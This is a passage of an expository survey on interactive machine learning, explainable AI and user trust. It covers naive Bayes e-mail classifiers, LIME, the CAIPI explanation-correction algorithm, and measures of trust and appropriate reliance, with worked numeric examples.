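# Interactivity, Explanations and Trust in Machine Learning

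## Two ways to open a model to its users

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The resulting set of rules is called a model. Most people who use models had no part in building them. A doctor may read a risk score, for example, or an office worker may open an inbox that a mail program has already sorted. These users have to decide how far to trust the model, and they may also want to know why it gave a particular answer or to correct that answer. Trust comes up in research on both explainable AI and interactive machine learning, but the first deals mainly with explaining answers and the second with correcting them.

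Researchers use "interactive" to describe two different things that can look almost the same on a screen. A person can change a model so that it gives different answers from then on, or explore an explanation by asking questions without changing the model.

### A classifier for hockey and baseball

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine that they had to sort their boss's inbox with the help of a classifier, a program that gives each message a label, here "hockey" or "baseball". The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of internet discussion posts that includes about 2,000 on the two sports.

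The researchers trained the classifier on 16 correctly labeled messages, eight per sport, and then tested it on 796 others. It classified 76.5% of them correctly, which is its test accuracy. After training on 200 messages, it got 94.4%. Test accuracy is the usual estimate of how well a model will do in use, but it is a good estimate only if the test messages resemble the ones that will arrive later.

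The model itself is simple enough to work by hand. It is a "naive Bayes" classifier, which counts words. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, used the same kind of model on the same two sports and give the formula for the probability of a word $w$ in messages of class $c$:

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

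Here $F_{wc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages of that class, and $p_{wc}$ is a small constant, usually 1, that keeps the probability of an unseen word above zero. The sums run over every word in the vocabulary. For each class, the program multiplies together the probabilities of all the words in a new message and the share of training messages in that class. It then picks the class with the larger product.

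Suppose the vocabulary has 100 words, and the training messages for each sport contain 900 words in total. "Stanley" (as in the Stanley Cup) occurs four times under hockey and never under baseball. Its probability is then 5/1000 for hockey and 1/1000 for baseball, so each "Stanley" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by five.

### Who picks the examples, and who sees the answer

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that labelling one minute of recorded speech takes ten minutes word by word and nearly seven hours sound by sound. Active learning aims to reduce this work by having the model choose which examples a person labels. A common rule is to pick the example the current model is least certain about, get a label for it, retrain, and repeat. Settles reports that a classifier for hockey and baseball posts reached an accuracy of 0.810 after 30 posts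 picked this way were labelled, compared with 0.730 after 30 picked at random. The person labelling sees each example and a request for a label, but not the model's prediction.

In coactive learning, the user does see the model's answer and corrects it if necessary. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) introduced the idea in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, for outputs more complex than a single label. (With only two labels, any correction is automatically the right answer.) Their standard example is a search engine that shows the results A, B, C, D. If the user clicks on B and D, the program infers that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. This order only has to be better than the one shown, not the best possible. That is, $U(x, \bar{y}) > U(x, y)$, where $U$ is the usefulness of a result to the user, $x$ the query, $y$ the result shown and $\bar{y}$ the user's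 improved version.

After each correction, the algorithm adds the features of the user's version to the model's weights and subtracts the features of the version shown. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that if every correction closes at least some fixed fraction of the gap to the best answer, the average gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. The proof assumes that usefulness is a weighted sum of the features. They also tested whether clicks provide such corrections, using records of 16 students searching with Google. The ranking rebuilt from the clicks was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

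### An explanation of one e-mail

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, usually by listing the input features that influenced it most. For an e-mail, the features are words. Smith-Renner and colleagues highlighted the three words in each message whose probabilities under baseball and hockey differed most. EluciDebug, a prototype by Kulesza and colleagues, showed a word cloud instead. "Stanley" appeared larger than "tiger" because the ratio of its two probabilities was larger, and it was blue, the colour for hockey. A bar graph below the cloud showed how many messages each folder held, since folder size is also a factor in the product.

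Both explanations come from the model's numbers, but they can conflict. Using the difference between two probabilities favours common words, while using their ratio favours rare and distinctive ones. A word with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 scores higher than "stanley" by difference but much lower by ratio. The three-word method can even highlight a word that points towards the other sport. An explanation can therefore be accurate and still depend on what its designer chose to leave out.

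More complex models, such as neural networks, have no table of word probabilities to read from. For these, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, a method that works on any classifier from the outside. It makes many copies of the message with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum of words to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. Formally it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

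$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the real model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the message, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of words. The weights in $g$ are the explanation.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) shows how to read one of these explanations. A classifier gives a post a probability of 0.58 of being about atheism, and the word "Posting" has a weight of 0.15. Removing the word should lower the probability to 0.43. But the weight comes from the stand-in model $g$, so the real model's probability may change by a somewhat different amount.

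Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts on atheism from posts on Christianity and got 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The classifier had learned to use the word "Posting", which comes from the posts' header lines and has nothing to do with atheism. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A feature like this, which is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not in use, is a confounder. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test messages had the same headers. Smith-Renner and colleagues had the same concern about their sports e-mails, so they deleted the "From:" lines before training to prevent the classifier from learning which senders were hockey fans.

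### Changing the model

Suppose they had left those lines in, and one enthusiast had written half the hockey messages. What could a user do about it?

In instance-level feedback, the simplest kind, a user confirms or corrects the program's answer on one e-mail, and the program adds the message and its label to the training set. This works well enough when the answer is wrong. But when the enthusiast writes about hockey, the answer is right, and confirming it strengthens the confounder by adding another example that links that address with hockey.

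With feature-level feedback, the user says which words should count. In EluciDebug each word has a bar for each sport, and dragging the hockey bar for "stanley" upwards raises the constant $p$ in the formula above. In the worked example, raising $p$ from 1 to 6 gives the word a probability of 10/1005 for hockey, so a single "stanley" multiplies the odds of hockey by about ten instead of five. Users could also add words or delete them, including the address. Smith-Renner and colleagues had people type in the three most useful words for each e-mail and say which sport they belonged to. About half of these people never saw an explanation, so they chose words without knowing which ones the model was using.

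In explanation correction, the model answers "hockey" and highlights the enthusiast's address, and the user marks the address as irrelevant. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe such a model as right for the wrong reasons. Their algorithm turns the user's marks into extra training examples. They call this approach explanatory interactive learning, in which the model explains its predictions as it learns and the user may correct the explanations.

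Interactive machine learning covers all of this, as long as the person gives input repeatedly and sees the results. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes the model updates as rapid, focused and incremental. Each update happens immediately, changes one aspect of the model, and is small enough that the user can see its effect. In the traditional process, a specialist collects comments from subject experts, adjusts many things together, and returns with a model that may be very different.

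### Questioning an explanation

Users can also question a model that nobody may alter. Weld and Bansal, in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), imagine a system that takes follow-up questions after a first explanation. A user could ask for more detail, restrict the explanation to one kind of case, or ask for the smallest change to the input that would produce a different answer. For the same hockey e-mail, that last request might produce the counterfactual explanation that the model would have labeled the e-mail "baseball" if "stanley" had been "pitcher".

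In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe EluciDebug as letting users interact with the underlying model but not with the explanations themselves. They call an explanation interactive only when the user can shape its content, for instance by ruling out certain features from a counterfactual. This definition is stricter than most, and it excludes systems that merely let users click between several ready-made charts. A looser definition, which is more convenient for surveying the field, counts an explanation as interactive if the user can question, filter or probe it without changing the model.

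*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) groups both activities under interactivity, then separates them by whether users inspect explanations or correct them. That distinction seems right, and it can be tested by running the model on the same batch of e-mails before and after the user does whatever the interface allows. If the user's actions can change any of the answers, the user has been changing the model; otherwise, the user has been questioning it.

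Users who question a fixed model gather evidence about the same model throughout, but users who correct a model change it while deciding whether to trust it, so an opinion from ten minutes ago may be out of date. The two approaches also carry different risks. Kulesza and colleagues worried that users would make the predictions worse, and gave EluciDebug an unlimited undo button. Sokol and Flach worried that a malicious user could ask enough questions to copy the model or learn how to game it.

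### Four awkward controls

A thumbs-down button beside each e-mail gives the model instance-level feedback only if the clicks go into the next round of training, which may be weeks away. The user cannot see whether they do, and if they go into a report for the product team instead, the model may never change. Even when the clicks do train the model, this is not interactive machine learning, because the user never sees a result and so cannot adapt the next input to it. Sokol and Flach say that designers should tell users whether feedback takes effect immediately or after a delay. EluciDebug went further and marked every change, using green and red arrows to show numbers going up or down and a grey background for any message whose predicted folder had just changed. Kulesza and colleagues did this because a study of learning thermostats had found that people stop giving feedback to a system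 that appears to ignore it.

A what-if slider changes only the input, not the model. The user can lower the number of times "stanley" occurs in a message and watch the prediction shift towards baseball. The model will still classify later messages as it would have anyway, even though moving the slider feels like steering it. Users can't tell from a slider's appearance whether it changes the model or only the input. EluciDebug had both a control that changed the model and one that didn't in the same window. Dragging a word's bar changed the model. Typing a word into the search box showed how many messages contained it, so that the user could judge whether it was worth adding, and the model changed only if the user then added it.

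Follow-up questions to a chatbot are harder to classify. If the chatbot only discusses the e-mail classifier, the conversation changes only the user's understanding, as in the free-form conversations about static explanations that *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) examines. But the chatbot may also do the sorting itself. The user might ask why it chose "hockey", learn that the sender's name played a part, and tell it to ignore names. The next ten answers may well be different, because a language model's output depends on the whole conversation so far. Its trained parameters stay the same, though, and a new conversation starts from scratch. By the test of running the batch again, the user has changed the model within this conversation but only questioned it outside. It is probably best to state that scope instead of forcing the case into one category.

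A control can also do nothing while the user believes that it works. Smith-Renner and colleagues built one on purpose. They told participants that the model would take in their feedback after 20 e-mails, but during the study it never did. This let them measure how people react to giving feedback separately from how well a model uses it. Such a control belongs with neither activity if it is classified by its effect, but users experience it as feedback, and their attitudes can only respond to that experience. A study of interactivity and trust therefore has to distinguish what a control does from what its user thinks it does.

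### What each tradition counted as success

The interactive tradition is the older one. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, trace it to the query learning of the 1980s, in which an algorithm identifies an unknown concept by sending queries to a source that knows the answer. Early work assumed that the source would answer any query. But Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which a neural network composed its own queries about handwriting, and many of the images were hybrids that no human could recognise as a character. Active learning from a pool of real examples avoided that problem. Researchers judged its methods by their learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of labels, and a higher curve meant a better method.

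Researchers in human-computer interaction focused more on the person. Fails and Olsen introduced the term "interactive machine learning" to that community in 2003 with a program called Crayons. People with no training in machine learning used it to teach a classifier to pick out things like a hand in a photograph, by painting over the parts it got wrong. The community judged such systems by whether these users could quickly get the classifier they wanted. Amershi and colleagues collected evidence that people dislike serving as a source of labels. Participants who taught a robot that constantly asked questions found this annoying, and some said they had stopped thinking about what they were teaching.

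Researchers in explainable AI had a different goal. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations that were faithful to the model near the example being explained and simple enough for a person to understand. In their tests, non-experts used their method, LIME, to pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world, and to find misleading words whose removal improved a classifier. Later work drew on Miller's review of how people explain things to one another. According to *Selective Explanations* (2023), Miller described human explanations as contrastive, selective and social, and the social aspect inspired various kinds of interactive explanation. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) found that practitioners also wanted interactive explanations, and that many liked the idea of asking questions in ordinary language. Still, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine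 Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) described the people who received explanations as "passive observers" with no control over the system.

In 2018 Teso and Kersting wrote that the machine-learning literature had "largely ignored" the link between interacting, explaining and building trust. They argued that methods for explaining models left out interaction between the user and the learner, and that active and coactive learning left out trust.

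## What trust is, and how it differs from reliance

Teso and Kersting complained that active and coactive learning left out trust, which researchers have variously defined as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a kind of action. One widely used definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

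Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who can see at a glance that an e-mail is about hockey does not need to trust the classifier, because nothing is uncertain. If a message lands in the wrong folder and the person loses nothing, they are not vulnerable. People who sort an imaginary boss's inbox for an experiment are barely vulnerable, so their answers about trust may be a weak guide to how they would feel with a real boss.

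Reliance is what the user does, such as following the system's advice or overriding it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because other factors can intervene. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may think it is more trouble than it is worth.

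The main rival definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See objected to defining trust as an intention or a behaviour, because the effects of workload or self-confidence would then look like effects of trust. Researchers still have not settled on a definition. The supplement to *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2020), a survey of experimental methods, lists eleven. Nine studies use Lee and See's, the most common, and five use Mayer's. Only 30% of the studies use any of the eleven, so the rest presumably left the word undefined.

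### Trusting one source and using another

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found students whose trust and reliance went in opposite directions. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of short answers to electrical engineering questions, one from a human source and one from a language model. Some answers were correct and others contained deliberate errors. The first round didn't label the sources. Of the two later rounds, one labeled them accurately and the other swapped the labels. The students also talked about where they go for help.

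The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors, who knew the subject and had taught it before, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI systems a great deal even though they doubted them, calling them weak at mathematics and prone to making things up. One student who distrusted the AI's accuracy explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

The study is small, and its students volunteered through class forums and referrals. They reported their own reliance, and nobody recorded how often they asked an AI or a teaching assistant. The study also compares two sources of help, so it cannot show that a student's reliance rises as trust falls. But a few clear cases are enough to show that reliance doesn't always match trust. The result seems to fit Lee and See's framework quite well, since embarrassment and the time of night are the kind of factors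 that can intervene between an attitude and a behaviour. Pal and colleagues, however, present it as a challenge to that framework.

Heavy use of a distrusted source may not be a mistake, because a student who checks every answer can use a system constantly and still follow few of its errors. Another student admitted using AI more than was probably wise, but also mentioned checking its answers in private.

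### Perceived accuracy, satisfaction and acceptance

Perceived accuracy is the user's belief about how often the system is right. It affects trust, but the same belief can lead to different levels of trust when the stakes differ. A user who thinks a classifier is right 95% of the time might trust it with hockey news but not with messages from a lawyer.

Satisfaction is contentment with the experience or its outcome. A user may enjoy a fast, tidy mail program without believing that it sorts messages correctly, or may find an accurate one irritating.

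Acceptance is the decision to use a system. An employer can make that decision for the user, who then has to work with the system whether or not they trust it. How far acceptance differs from reliance depends on the task. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, contrast decision support, where the user judges each piece of advice, with tasks such as autonomous driving, where the user has to trust the system as a whole or not at all. A passenger who accepts a driverless car has more or less relied on it already, while an office worker who accepts a mail classifier still has to decide whether to rely on it for each message.

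### One hundred cases

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80 of them. Users A and B both follow 72 of the right answers, but A also follows 16 of the wrong ones, while B follows only 4. Because each case has two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one, so A gets 4 extra cases right by overruling the AI and B gets 16. The last column shows a user who follows every answer.

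| | User A | User B | Always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 72 | 72 | 80 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Answers followed in total | 88 | 76 | 100 |
| Correct final decisions | 76 | 88 | 80 |

B relies on the AI less than A does and gets better results. That does not make less reliance better in general, because the person who always follows relies on the AI most and still beats A. What matters is which answers a user follows. If $p$ is the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of its right answers that the user follows and $w$ the share of its wrong ones, the user's own accuracy is

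$$p\,r + (1-p)(1-w)$$

For A this is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$, and for B it is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.88$.

The formula also shows why extra trust can look like an improvement. If a user becomes more willing to follow all of the AI's advice, so that $r$ and $w$ both rise by $\delta$, accuracy changes by $(2p-1)\delta$. Accuracy therefore rises if the AI is right 80% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls if it is right less often than that. In an experiment with an accurate AI, users can thus score higher by trusting all its advice more. B's advantage over A comes instead from a much wider gap between $r$ and $w$.

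Lee and See's goal is therefore calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system performs, rather than more trust. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

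Calibration to the system's average performance is not enough. Suppose a user knows that the AI is right 80% of the time and so follows 80% of its answers, picked at random. In 100 decisions, this user follows 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones and decides correctly 68 times, fewer than anyone in the table. Lee and See therefore add two requirements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. Specificity is how closely that trust follows particular functions of the system, or the system's performance from moment to moment. A user who knows that the e-mail classifier relies on one hockey fan's address has specific trust, and can overrule the classifier when that fan writes about baseball.

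### The argument from competence, understandability and directability

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), the published version of their 2018 paper, Teso and Kersting argue for a learner that explains itself. They take their account of trust from Hoffman and colleagues (2013).

1. One person's trust in another depends on how competent, benevolent and understandable the other seems, and on directability, which is how far the first person "can rapidly assert control or influence when something goes wrong".
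2. Trust in machines follows a similar pattern, except that it often makes no sense to call a machine benevolent or malevolent.
3. Users can judge a learner's competence by watching its behaviour and beliefs over time.
4. Explanations of its decisions make the learner more understandable.
5. The power to teach it how to act and what to believe makes it directable.
6. A learner that explains its predictions and accepts corrections therefore gives users better grounds for trusting it, or for distrusting it.

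Ordinary active learning offers very little of this, and showing the user the model's predictions, as coactive learning does, is not enough. An active learner queries the cases it is most likely to get wrong, so a user who saw only its predictions on those cases would get a poor impression of its competence. Teso and Kersting conclude that the user also needs explanations.

The argument has a gap at the word "seems". Hoffman and colleagues list what makes people trust a system, which may differ from what makes that trust deserved. For example, the feedback control in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study made a model look as if users could direct it, but the control had no effect during the study. The argument supports better-founded trust, rather than just more trust, only if the explanations match what the model actually does and the corrections change it.

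Competence is the basis for trust that carries over most easily from people to machines. Lee and See call the machine version performance, meaning how reliably the system achieves the operator's goals. A machine's good record can still mislead, because the machine may have earned it in a way few people would. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier, for example, based its predictions on the word "Posting".

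Research on automation has also long linked understandability to trust. In the three-stage account of Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), trust begins with an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand and predict what the system will do. This is a demanding standard for an explanation, because three highlighted words may account for one e-mail and still leave the user unable to predict what the system will do with the next. Understanding can also reduce trust, and should when it reveals a bad rule. Experiments have to test whether explanations have these effects in practice.

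Teso and Kersting are right that benevolence transfers badly to machines, but accounts of trust in machines still include something like it. *Mortal vs. Machine*, a scale for comparing trust in people and robots, leaves benevolence out because current robots cannot show genuine goodwill and because such questions made many respondents drop out. It measures value congruence instead, the match between the robot's priorities and the user's. Lee and See use "purpose", which covers what the designers built the system for and whether people are using it that way. A mail program could be competent, easy to understand and easy to correct, and still push advertisers' messages to the top because its maker wanted it to.

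Directability is the most doubtful of the three. A colleague told to "ignore the sender's name" can usually do so at once for every later message, but a model may need retraining, and the correction may not affect later messages as the user intended. If the retraining happens weeks later, the user cannot assert control "rapidly" in Hoffman and colleagues' sense.

Mayer defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can control that party. Someone who can immediately undo any error a learner makes is hardly vulnerable, and so needs to trust it less. Directability might therefore make people more willing to use a learner without making them trust it more. An experiment that measured only willingness to use the learner could not show whether trust had increased.

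### Asking people about trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask a single question, such as the psychologist Bonnie Muir's "Overall how much do you trust the system?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers can ask it repeatedly during an experiment without tiring participants, which is useful when a model is changing. But users A and B could both answer 7 for different reasons, and the number doesn't show what those reasons are.

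Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale (2000) has 25 statements in five groups of five: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. Separate group scores can show whether an explanation changed perceived understandability but not faith. An overall score is harder to interpret, because an explanation that makes the system easier to follow raises the total through the understandability items even when nothing else has changed. One attachment item, "I like using the system for decision making", sounds more like satisfaction. Agreement with a faith item such as "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct" could well be a sign of overtrust. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale, notes that the affective parts are the strongest indicators of trust and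 that no full validation has appeared.

None of the 25 statements is about whether the user can correct the system, and neither are any of the 12 statements in another common scale, the Trust in Automation scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). A study could therefore give users real control over a model, measure trust with either scale, and fail to detect the change in directability. Jian's scale also includes "The system is deceptive" and "The system has integrity", which seem inconsistent with the view that machines have no good or bad will.

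Jian's scale has technical problems too. The expert reviewers in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) point out that its developers tested single words but published full statements, and did not report how they turned the words into statements. Researchers continue to develop new scales for particular uses, such as the one for medical support systems in *Human and AI Trust* (2025).

A user's estimate of a system's accuracy is a useful measure because it can be checked against the true figure. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around faces. After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy, and the researchers compared the estimate with the true figure. They treated this as an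 indirect measure of trust, citing earlier evidence that people who underestimate a system's accuracy come to mistrust it. They were wise to also give a separate trust questionnaire at the end. A correct estimate doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance, since User A could estimate the AI's accuracy at exactly 80% and still follow 16 of its 20 wrong answers.

Teso and Kersting's measure of trust was closer to perceived accuracy than to trust in Lee and See's sense. They showed 17 undergraduates records of a system learning to classify tiny images, then asked whether it had learned to classify correctly, whether it had learned the right rule, and whether the students wanted to check it on ten more images. The first two questions are about beliefs. The third is closer to trust, since people who trust a system may feel less need to check it, but students could also want to see more images out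 of curiosity. The students also had nothing to lose if the system was wrong.

### Watching what people do

A reliance rate is the share of all decisions in which the user agrees with the system. It is 88% for User A and 76% for User B, so it ranks them in the wrong order if the aim is good decisions. The rate of agreement with wrong advice is more informative, at 80% for A and 20% for B. But someone who rejects every answer scores a perfect 0% on it, so it needs to be paired with a measure of under-reliance, the share of right answers that the user rejects, which is 10% for both.

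Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers measure appropriate reliance. They searched two databases for work since 2018, found 729 records, and kept 22 experiments that measured it through behaviour. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, in 16 studies, followed by over-reliance in 13. Only eight measured under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

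Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. This seems right as a point about definitions, and the 100 cases support it. But their review classifies and counts measures and does not pool data to find out how well trust ratings predict behaviour, so a rating might still be a useful rough predictor in some settings.

Ten of the studies took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which considers only whether the advice and the final decision were right. Another ten also recorded the user's answer before the advice appeared, which can change how we judge User A. Suppose A and B each initially answered correctly on 60 of the 80 cases that the AI got right, and on 16 of the 20 that it got wrong. Each would have made 76 correct decisions without the AI.

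When A and B were wrong and the AI was right, each switched to the AI's answer in 12 of 20 cases. Researchers call this share relative AI reliance, and it is 60% for both. When they were right and the AI was wrong, B kept the correct answer in all 16 cases and A in only 4. This share, called relative self-reliance, is 100% for B and 25% for A. By following the AI's advice, A corrected 12 errors but made 12 new ones, so A's overall accuracy did not change.

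A could have chosen the same 16 wrong answers before seeing the AI's, in which case the AI misled A on none of them. A's final decisions would be the same as if the AI had misled A, so only A's first answers could show which happened.

The remaining two studies took a "dominance" view, which considers whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the user. When a user starts out wrong and switches to the AI's right answer, the traditional view counts this as appropriate reliance, while the dominance view calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Two papers may also mean different things by ordinary "over-reliance", because the formulas for it vary. One in the review's appendix divides the number of right first answers that the user changed to wrong ones by the number of cases in which the user and AI initially disagreed. In the first history, that gives A an over-reliance of 12 out of 36,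 or 33%, instead of 80%.

Raees and Papangelis also found little work on reliance that develops over time, or on users who can contest or change the AI's advice. Measures designed for an AI that doesn't change can mislead when the user's corrections also train it. Suppose a user's corrections raise the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%, while the user keeps following 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The user's correct decisions would rise from 76 to 83 out of 100, even though the user had become no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

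## How a model learns from corrections to its explanations

The only correction most classifiers accept is a new label. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009), Stumpf and colleagues asked what else users might want to tell them. In the first of three experiments, people read explanations of how a program had sorted e-mails and thought aloud while giving the program any feedback they liked. The researchers then built some of this feedback into learning algorithms and measured the effect on accuracy. They concluded that people could give feedback richer than "right" or "wrong", and that programs could use it. A preliminary study for *Editable XAI* (2026) also looked at what users want to change, by having 14 people write and edit classification rules that they could agree with while trying to make the rules more accurate.

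Stumpf also worked on EluciDebug, the prototype with a draggable bar for each word. Kulesza and colleagues tested it with 77 people, some of whom used a version without explanations or word controls. Those with the full version understood the classifier 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The full version added explanations and controls together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

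EluciDebug could turn a dragged bar into a correction because naive Bayes stores a separate number for each pair of word and sport. Teso and Kersting wanted a way to correct any classifier's explanations.

### One round of CAIPI

Teso and Kersting named their algorithm CAIPI after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because it uses LIME for its explanations. CAIPI starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, then repeats six steps.

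1. The program trains a model $f$ on the labelled examples.
2. It selects an example $x$ from the pool, typically one that the model is unsure about.
3. The model predicts a label $\hat{y}$.
4. LIME explains the prediction.
5. The user sees the example, the prediction and the explanation, and replies with the right label and, if necessary, a correction to the explanation.
6. The program turns the correction into new training examples, called counterexamples, and adds them to the labelled set along with $x$.

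The loop ends when the model is good enough or the user has answered an agreed number of queries.

In step 4, LIME fits its usual weighted sum, $g(x') = w \cdot \psi(x') + b$, where $\psi$ records which components, such as words, are present. It picks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{x' \in S} k(x, x')\,\bigl(f(x') - g(x')\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_0 \le m$$

Here $S$ is the set of random variations on the example, $k(x, x')$ is larger for variations closer to the example, and $m$ is the upper limit on $\|w\|_0$, the number of nonzero weights. Components with positive weights push the model towards its prediction, and those with negative weights push it away.

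The user's correction is a set of components:

$$C = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \text{ and the user believes component } j \text{ is irrelevant} \,\}$$

For each component in $C$, the program makes $c$ copies of the example. In each copy, it keeps the label but changes that component, either at random or to a value from another example of the same class. If the user marks two words and $c = 3$, the program produces six counterexamples. The user can remove a word that the explanation wrongly includes but cannot add one that it wrongly omits.

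In CAIPI, the user corrects nothing if the prediction and its explanation are both right. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies only the right label, as in ordinary active learning. The user corrects the explanation only when the prediction is right for the wrong reasons.

The method depends on LIME describing the model accurately. Since LIME samples its variations at random, it can explain the same prediction differently on different runs. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the components that came up most often. Instability matters more when users correct explanations than when they only read them, because they may strike out a word that the model hardly uses. Explanations can also be very poor in the first few rounds, when the model has learned little. In the 2018 version of the paper, Teso and Kersting warned that these could draw the user's attention to the wrong parts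 of an example, and suggested hiding explanations until the model had some training.

### A correction worked by hand

We return to the hockey enthusiast's e-mails and reduce each message to two features. The first, $\phi_1$, is $+1$ if the message contains "stanley" and $-1$ if it contains "pitcher". The second, $\phi_2$, is $+1$ if the message comes from the enthusiast's address and $-1$ otherwise. The training set has one hockey message, $(1, 1)$, and one baseball message, $(-1, -1)$.

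A linear support vector machine (SVM) gives each message a score, $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + b$, and labels the message "hockey" if the score is positive. Training finds the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every hockey message a score of at least 1 and every baseball message a score of at most $-1$. Here, the result is $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. The classifier labels both messages correctly, but half of its weight is on the address. When the enthusiast writes about baseball, the features are $(-1, 1)$ and the score is 0, so the classifier can't label the message.

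Now the user sees the hockey message with "stanley" and the address both highlighted, and marks the address as irrelevant. CAIPI copies the message, changes the address and keeps the label, which adds a hockey message at $(1, -1)$. The weights must now satisfy three conditions:

$$w_1 + w_2 + b \ge 1, \qquad w_1 - w_2 + b \ge 1, \qquad -w_1 - w_2 + b \le -1$$

Subtracting the last constraint from the middle one gives $2w_1 \ge 2$, so $w_1$ must be at least 1. The smallest weights that work are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, again with $b = 0$. The enthusiast's baseball message now scores $-1$, which is correct, although nobody labelled a message like it.

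Teso and Kersting's general argument is similar. Suppose two copies of a message both score exactly 1, the lowest score allowed. Because the scores are equal, the weights multiplied by the difference between the copies must equal zero. The copies differ only in the marked feature, so that feature's weight must be zero. In practice, counterexamples only approximate this, because a copy that scores well above 1 doesn't constrain the weights. For example, if a message contains so many hockey terms that it would score 5 from any address, correcting its explanation may not change the model.

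A mistaken correction affects the model just as strongly. If the user had struck out "stanley" instead, CAIPI would have added $(-1, 1)$ as a hockey message. The same calculation would then give $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, a classifier that uses only the address.

Counterexamples can be used with any model, but they work better on some than on others. The corrected copy would have very little effect on the naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often the address appears in hockey messages. A copy with a different address leaves that count unchanged and only slightly increases the total number of words. To cancel out the address's effect, the program would need baseball messages that contain it.

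### Penalties on gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already found a way to correct a model without making new examples. They changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

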